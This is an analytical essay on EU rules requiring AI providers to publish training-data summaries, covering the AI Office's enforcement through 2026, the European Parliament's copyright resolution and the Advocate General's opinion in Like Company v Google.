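Providers do not have to disclose the proportions in which they mixed their sources, and they give the total size only in broad bands. For text, the middle band runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* welcomed the template's scope and its categories, which resembled the group's own proposal, but complained that the Commission had reduced the detail required.

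The list of domains is the most useful part for rights holders. A provider ranks the domains by the amount of content it scraped from each and lists the top 10%. Small and medium-sized firms list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower.

Suppose a large provider and a small one each scrape 2 million domains. The large provider must list 200,000 of them. The small one must list 5% of its domains or 1,000, whichever is lower, so it lists only 1,000, which is one domain in 2,000. The 5% figure matters only to small providers that scrape fewer than 20,000 domains. One that scraped 10,000 would list 500. Because domains are ranked by volume, either list will usually cover a much larger share of the text than of the domains.

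### What an author can find out

Suppose a novelist publishes short stories on her own website, and a large provider's crawler copies them along with pages from 2 million other domains. Her site contains little text and ranks about 900,000th, so it is missing from the list of 200,000 domains. It would also be missing if the crawler had never visited, so she cannot tell from the list whether her stories were copied.

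The rest of the summary is more useful to her. She can use the crawler's name to search her server's records for past visits and block future ones. The collection period may show whether the crawler was active before she opted out. From this she might establish that the crawler copied her pages, but not that the stories remained in the data after the provider filtered it.

An author on a bigger site would not necessarily learn more, because the list names only domains, such as "example.com", and not individual works. The list also leaves out pages that the provider obtained through a public dataset such as Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. A provider that relied on Common Crawl would name it, and the novelist would have to search the archive for her site. To do that, she would need to know which edition the provider used.

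She could also ask the provider whether it scraped protected content from a particular domain and used it for training. The Commission recommends that providers answer such requests from rights holders, but this is voluntary, and the Commission set no deadline for answering and no penalty for refusing. If the provider declines, Article 8 of the EU's directive on enforcing intellectual property rights allows courts to order disclosure in infringement proceedings, but she would first have to sue based on a suspicion.

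The AI Office will not settle the matter for her, because recital 108 rules out a work-by-work assessment. The Commission reasons that identifying each work would go beyond a "summary". That is a sound reading of the Act, but one stated purpose of the duty is to help copyright holders enforce their rights, and the template does little to help people with small websites do so.

### Enforcement since August 2026

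The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The AI Office could not enforce the duty for the first year. An exhaustive search in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only five summaries by 12 January 2026. In March, *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, an article in Tech Policy Press, reported that OpenAI, Google and xAI had still published none.

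The number of public summaries rose around the start of enforcement. The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin found 39 in early August, according to its *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). By early December, AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency* had counted 80, and the lab believed that another 46 models needed one. In August, MiniMax was the only Chinese provider the lab had found with a summary, but ByteDance, Tencent and DeepSeek have since published theirs.

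Both counts are approximate. Some of the 80 summaries cover several models, and some are for older models whose summaries are not yet due. Some of the 46 summaries counted as missing may exist, since the researchers had trouble finding many of the documents.

The lab grades each summary for transparency and for its usefulness to people who want to exercise their rights. A selection from its December table:

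| Provider and model | Transparency | Usefulness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pleias, Baguettotron and Monad | A+ | A+ |
| Swiss AI Initiative, Apertus | A | A+ |
| Google, Gemini 3 Pro | C+ | C |
| Mistral, Mistral Large 3 | C | C |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | C+ | D+ |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek, DeepSeek-V4 | D+ | D+ |
| Microsoft, Phi-4 | D | F |

The grades are the lab's own judgement, and the AI Office may disagree. Still, the grades suggest that the template is not too hard to complete, since small developers with far fewer lawyers got the best marks. But some of those developers have less to fear from disclosure. Pleias, for instance, trains on openly licensed and public-domain material.

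The gaps the lab found in August are harder to dispute than its grades. No provider had named the websites it crawled, although the template requires the list of top domains. Most providers acknowledged using Common Crawl but didn't give the edition, and some, including Mistral, left out their crawlers' names. The summaries would have given the imaginary novelist almost none of the clues described above. In 2023 Keller had expected even high-level descriptions to be enough for outsiders to judge whether a provider's sources were lawfully accessible, but the first summaries fell well short of that.

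Orr (2026) argues in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that even a complete list of data does not reveal the practices, standards and reasons behind a developer's choices, and that accountability also depends on these.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It has also opened a complaint tool. In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said the Commission had asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. The companies included developers that had not published the training-data form and others that had ignored informal questions about copyright.

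A company that does not reply can expect a second request and then a fine for not answering. If a provider breaches the duty itself, the Commission can demand corrections and fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can also restrict a model's access to the EU market.

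No fine over a training-data summary had been reported by early December 2026. The further questions the Commission sent to OpenAI and Anthropic in November were about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). In October, Creative Commons urged the Commission in *Key Issues* (2026) to develop best practices for carrying out the summary duty and filling in the template.

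## The 2026 copyright resolution and the opinion on amending the Act

JURI returned to training data in 2025 with an own-initiative report on copyright and generative AI, and Axel Voss was again its rapporteur. The European Parliament's *Draft Report on Copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2025), which he drafted, is dated 27 June 2025, four weeks before the Commission published its template. The committee adopted a version with twice as many paragraphs on 28 January 2026, by 17 votes to 3 with 2 abstentions, according to the roll call in the European Parliament's *Report on copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026). Supporters ranged from The Left to the national-conservative ECR group. Henrik Dahl, a member of Voss's EPP group, and two members of far-right groups voted against.

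The European Parliament adopted the resolution, *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026), in plenary on 10 March 2026. The vote was 460 to 71, with 88 abstentions, according to Parliament's summary. The resolution is not binding. It is also weaker than JURI's 2020 reports on ethics and liability, which formally requested legislation. The Commission must give reasons if it refuses such a request, but not if it declines to act on an ordinary own-initiative resolution.

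### What the Parliament asked for

The Parliament wanted more detail than Article 53 of the AI Act requires, from more companies, about more kinds of use.

In paragraph 12, it asked the Commission to propose that companies give documentation of their sources to a trusted intermediary, such as the EU Intellectual Property Office (EUIPO), which registers trade marks and designs. The intermediary would notify rights holders that a company had used their works, and would check whether companies met their obligations. The novelist with the small website would then receive a notice instead of having to search a web archive herself, but only if the intermediary could connect a copied page with her, which it might not be able to do.

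The duties would cover deployers and providers of AI systems as well as providers of models. This is partly because of retrieval-augmented generation, in which a chatbot fetches web pages while answering a question. A newspaper article can reach a chatbot's users this way without ever having been in the training data, so even a complete training-data summary would not reveal its use. Extending the duties to deployers makes sense for this kind of use but less sense for training, because a bank that buys a chatbot for its customers has no way of knowing what the developer trained the model on.

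The Parliament wanted crawlers that do this continuous copying to identify themselves to website operators, and it wanted companies to keep detailed records of their crawling. A log of visits could show when a crawler came to a particular site, whereas the Commission's template covers a model as a whole.

The request with the most legal force is in paragraph 24. If a company had not fully met its transparency obligations, a court would presume that it had used the protected works in question unless the company proved otherwise. At present, the rights holder has to prove the copying. The change would give companies a reason to keep good records, since they would struggle to rebut the presumption without them. A company that lost would also pay the rights holder's reasonable costs, but the resolution has no matching rule for a rights holder who loses.

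Paragraph 16 goes further on training outside the EU than recital 106 of the Act, which requires a copyright policy. The Parliament affirmed that EU copyright law itself should apply to such training, and that the EU should bar models trained in breach of that law from its market.

The Parliament gave the press special attention. Under paragraph 6, AI companies would need rights holders' express consent for uses beyond training, such as retrieval, so silence would no longer count as permission. The Parliament also asked the Commission to assess ways to make AI companies compensate news outlets whose traffic and revenue they divert. These requests are hard to reconcile with recital AC, according to which models must take in "the full spectrum of press publications", because a publisher cannot have full control over its articles if every model has to include them.

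### Where the itemised list stands

The demand that attracted the most attention was for a list of every protected work used in training. It appears only in recital Y, as part of the Parliament's reasons. The numbered paragraphs, which contain the Parliament's requests, do not mention an itemised list.

Paragraph 12 is softer in other ways. It recommends that the Commission keep working with AI providers to improve the template, which would make little sense if a full list were about to replace it. It also calls for a balance between transparency and the protection of trade secrets, at least for crawling records. Recital Y is again stricter, stating that the mere identity of the content used is not a trade secret.

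The difference affects how often the presumption would apply. Paragraph 24 refers to the transparency obligations "set out in this resolution", without specifying which ones. If they include the itemised list, almost every provider would fail to comply fully, because no one can reliably identify all the protected works in billions of web pages, so the presumption would nearly always apply. If they are only the obligations in paragraph 12, a careful provider could avoid it. A Commission official drafting a law from this text would have to choose between the two readings, and could cite the resolution in support of either.

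### How the draft changed

| Subject | Voss's draft, June 2025 | Resolution, March 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Failure to be transparent | Irrebuttable presumption that works were used | Rebuttable presumption |
| Payment | Immediate duty on providers to pay | Commission to examine whether payment for past uses is possible |
| Text and data mining exception | New exception for AI training, or a wider Article 4, with an opt-out | Swift clarification of the present rules |
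| Opt-outs | Central register run by the EUIPO | Commission to assess whether such tools are necessary and feasible |
| Training abroad | Recital on adapting the principle of territoriality | Paragraph 16, with a ban from the market |
| List of works | Recital O | Recital Y |

The irrebuttable presumption was the harshest part of the draft. Under it, a company with a gap in its documentation would have counted as having used a work even if it could prove it had never copied the work. That is a penalty rather than a rule of evidence, and the Parliament was right to drop it.

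The resolution also left out a proposal that would have helped developers. Voss had argued that Article 4 of the Copyright Directive did not cover the training of generative AI, and he wanted the law to allow it explicitly unless the rights holder opted out. In paragraph 2, the Parliament found current copyright law insufficient and asked for an additional legal framework, with an emphasis on licensing. In paragraph 15, it asked for an urgent assessment "without presupposing the need for legislative revision". The two requests are hard to reconcile. Members seem to have agreed that there was a problem but not on whether it needed a new law.

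Voss kept part of his original plan in the committee report's explanatory statement, which the plenary does not vote on. He proposed a temporary flat-rate fee of 5 to 7% of global turnover. A company with a turnover of €10 billion would pay €500 million to €700 million, about twice the highest fine it could face for breaching Article 53. But the resolution, which Voss steered through the Parliament as rapporteur, rejects any global licence in exchange for a flat-rate payment.

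### Objections and replies

Quintais's 2023 objection that developers cannot tell which of their materials are protected applies again to the itemised list. Voss replied in the explanatory statement that a summary can never show whether a company used a particular work, "precisely because it is a summary". If trade secrets prevented publication, the company could give the list to an intermediary.

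This addresses secrecy but not identification. A more workable version would have companies hand over a list of every file and web address they copied, protected or not, and let the intermediary match them to protected works. The Parliament did not ask for that, but it made the somewhat similar suggestion that rights holders watermark their works and developers provide tools to search for the marks.

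Paragraph 16 faces the same territorial objection as recital 106. MLex's *If EU copyright and AI rules conflict over territoriality* (2025), published before the resolution, reported Quintais's view that the recital had brought more confusion than clarity. The Parliament's justification, like the recital's, was fair competition. This is a better argument for the market ban than for the claim that EU copyright law applies to copying abroad, which the Parliament hedged by adding "in accordance with EU and international law".

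Licensing also has critics. A group of copyright scholars wrote the *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling* for the case against Google, not about the resolution. It warned that a rash decision could push Europe towards a licensing economy in which large, mostly non-European companies would offer AI as a service, and the questions of creators' consent and revenue sharing would remain unresolved. The Parliament tried to guard against this by asking for voluntary, sector-by-sector collective licences that individual creators and small firms could also use.

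Voss conceded part of the critics' point. He expected a slowly growing licensing market to leave out some rights holders, since developers do not need every publisher's content and can ignore publishers with little bargaining power. Collective licences might help these publishers, but only if developers want to sign them.

The resolution asks the Commission to ensure that scientific, educational and non-commercial work is not restricted. Anyone who later sells the results would still need the rights holders' authorisation, which could cause difficulties for a university that releases a model and then starts a company based on it.

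Voss listed the AI developers Meta, Amazon, Anthropic, Midjourney and the German firm Aleph Alpha among the organisations that had given him input, along with Universal Music Group, Axel Springer and the German collecting society GEMA. The list does not include their positions, so it does not show why the draft changed.

### The Commission's reply and the consultation

The European Commission responded in spring 2026. It welcomed the resolution and defended the template as a "clear and uniform framework" that gives rights holders insight into training data, but promised to review the template in light of experience. It came closest to the Parliament's central demand when it also promised to explore whether rights holders needed "complementary mechanisms" to get the information they require for licensing and enforcement.

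The Commission was more forthcoming on opt-outs. It was finishing a study on a registry that would recognise works by their digital fingerprints, so that an opt-out could still apply when a photograph or song was copied to another website. A file such as robots.txt cannot do this because it applies to a website rather than a work. The registry resembles what Voss had proposed in his draft, although the Commission did not credit him and had its own reasons to study the idea.

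The Commission did not directly answer two of the Parliament's boldest requests. It listed paragraph 24 in the heading of its section on transparency but did not mention the presumption in the text below. Elsewhere it promised only to investigate ways of strengthening rights holders' position in enforcement. It did not address paragraph 16. On payment, it said it would look at new measures to make licences easier to conclude, but it said nothing specific about past uses.

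The Commission was already preparing a review of the Copyright Directive. On 29 September it opened a targeted consultation on possible future measures, as The Brussels Times' *EU probes copyright dilemmas from AI to live-event piracy in new consultation* (2026) reported. The consultation covered four subjects: the use of protected content in AI, the piracy of live events, payments to music performers and producers, and scientific research. Rights holders and AI providers had until 3 November to respond.

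Eleven national governments have since jointly called for new copyright rules, as Euronews' *Germany and 10 other EU countries urge new copyright rules* (2026) reported on 17 November. Their call may matter more than the resolution, because any new copyright law would need the Council's agreement.

### Like Company v Google

On the day the consultation closed, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar delivered his opinion in the first case on generative AI to reach the EU's Court of Justice. Like Company, a Hungarian operator of news portals, had sued Google over its Gemini chatbot. It alleged that Google had used its articles to train Gemini's models and to answer users' questions, and relied on the right the 2019 Copyright Directive gives press publishers over the online use of their publications.

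Szpunar advised the Court not to answer the questions about training because they were hypothetical. There was no evidence that Google had trained on Like Company's articles, and training is not an "online use" of a press publication. He still discussed the questions for completeness, and concluded that the text and data mining exception generally allows developers to train language models on protected works, though publishers can opt out (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia*, 2026). He cautioned that some of his views on the hypothetical questions were provisional and that he might refine them in later cases.

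Voss had argued nearly the opposite, writing in the explanatory statement that reliance on Article 4 was "probably not in line with international copyright principles". The main principle at issue is the three-step test, which allows an exception only in special cases, and only if it does not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work or unreasonably harm the rights holder. Szpunar applied the test and found no reason to read the exception more narrowly.

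If the Court eventually agrees with him, the presumption in paragraph 24 would be less useful than it appears. It would establish that a company had used a work, but that use would be lawful if the exception applied. The presumption would help the novelist if she had opted out in time, or if the company had copied her stories from a pirate site, because the exception requires lawful access. Otherwise, she could lose her case even if the company's use of her stories was established.

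Szpunar was more favourable to publishers on chatbot answers. In his view, Google can infringe their right if Gemini gets round a paywall or another effective technical barrier, or if its answer reproduces an article's form of expression so recognisably that the user no longer needs to read the original. Anyone may still repeat the facts. He also rejected Google's argument that publishers who put articles online without a paywall implicitly license their reuse (Rijo, 2026, *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*).

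Like Company's own example, an article about a singer who wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton, did little to support its claim. Gemini's summary described a pool, with dimensions, that the article had never mentioned. Details that a chatbot invents may be inaccurate, but they do not copy the publisher's expression, and according to Rijo the opinion suggests that this answer does not infringe.

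Under this reading, current law gives publishers some protection against retrieval, but much less than the express consent the Parliament wanted in every case. The judges began deliberating on 3 November and had not ruled by early December 2026.

### The Digital Omnibus on AI

While the copyright report was on its way to the plenary, JURI was also dealing with the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments to the AI Act that the Commission had proposed in November 2025. Its main purpose was to postpone the rules for high-risk systems, because the technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were late. The Commission also proposed that it and national governments encourage AI literacy among companies' staff, instead of requiring companies to ensure it. The proposal did not change the copyright provisions of Article 53.

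IMCO and LIBE again led on the bill to amend the Act, and JURI drafted an ordinary opinion on it in February 2026. The bill's AI literacy provisions were closest to JURI's earlier work, because the committee had asked for an AI literacy duty in 2022. The law adopted in 2026 changed that duty, but IMCO and LIBE negotiated the law, and the fact that JURI first proposed the duty does not show that it shaped the change. The Act still requires a summary of training data, and neither the itemised list nor the presumption of use has become law.
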